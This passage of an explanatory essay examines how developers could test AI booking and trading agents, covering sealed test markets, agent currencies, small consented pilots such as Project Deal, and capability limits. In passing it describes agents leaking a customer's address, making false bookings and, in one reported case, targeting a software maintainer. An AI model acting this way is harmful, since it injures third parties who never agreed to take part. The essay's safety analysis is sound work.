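The harm from a failed release also depends on how much the agents' market and the rest of the economy can affect each other, which Tomašev and colleagues call the market's permeability. They suggest that agents for higher-risk industries may first need tests in a fully sealed market. They consider such a market useless outside testing, because agents have to buy things that people want. They also doubt that anyone could guarantee a perfect seal.

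One of their proposals is a separate currency for agents, with some human oversight of its exchange for ordinary money. If a bidding war made the agents' currency worthless, the damage might then stay mostly inside the market. But assistants that pay in credits would still take up real rooms, and could still send insulting messages or reveal a customer's address. The developer would need separate limits on bookings, messages and access to personal data.

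Sealing the simulation more tightly also makes the incentives less realistic, as on a testnet. If nobody can exchange the credits for money, a month without fraud is weak evidence that the market is secure. If people can exchange them, the test attracts real thieves and causes real losses. Developers may not control whether the credits can be exchanged, since people set up markets for some Ethereum test tokens that were supposed to be worthless. Tomašev and his co-authors similarly argue that the permeability of a whole economy depends on many people's choices, so no single company can set it.

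### Small pilots and people who did not agree to them

Given these gaps, a developer might reasonably prefer to learn mainly from small live pilots. A week with fifty real customers can reveal wishes and complaints that no designer would have put into a simulator, and it provides the field data needed to set a safety factor. Project Deal produced useful evidence about unequal agents using goods worth only about $4,000, so any losses would have been small.

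Pilots are poor at finding rare failures, though. Even if Project Deal's 186 deals had been independent and none had caused serious harm, the upper limit on the rate of serious harm would still have been 1.6 per cent. A small pilot also can't show what happens when thousands of assistants compete for the same rooms.

The ethical objection is that a pilot can hurt people who never agreed to take part. The customer accepts the terms, but the hotel clerk who has to deal with 200 false bookings and the family that loses its room do not. The software maintainer whom Mythos 5 targeted had nothing to do with the British government's test. A low cap on spending protects the customer's money but does little for these people.

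Project Deal avoided most of this problem because the people on both sides of each trade had volunteered. A booking pilot could do the same by recruiting hotels as well as travellers, paying them and letting them withdraw. Volunteers are probably friendlier than strangers, so the developer would still learn little about fraud. The developer could then admit strangers gradually, telling each hotel that it is dealing with an experimental agent and offering a simple way to refuse.

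This is easier to justify for mistakes that a refund can fix. For rare and irreparable harm, a pilot small enough to be ethical is too small to measure the risk, and the simulated estimate may be wrong by a large factor. The developer can instead remove the agent's ability to cause that harm. For example, if the booking software requires the customer's approval to cancel a confirmed room, the developer doesn't need a million test runs to find out how often an assistant would cancel one by mistake.
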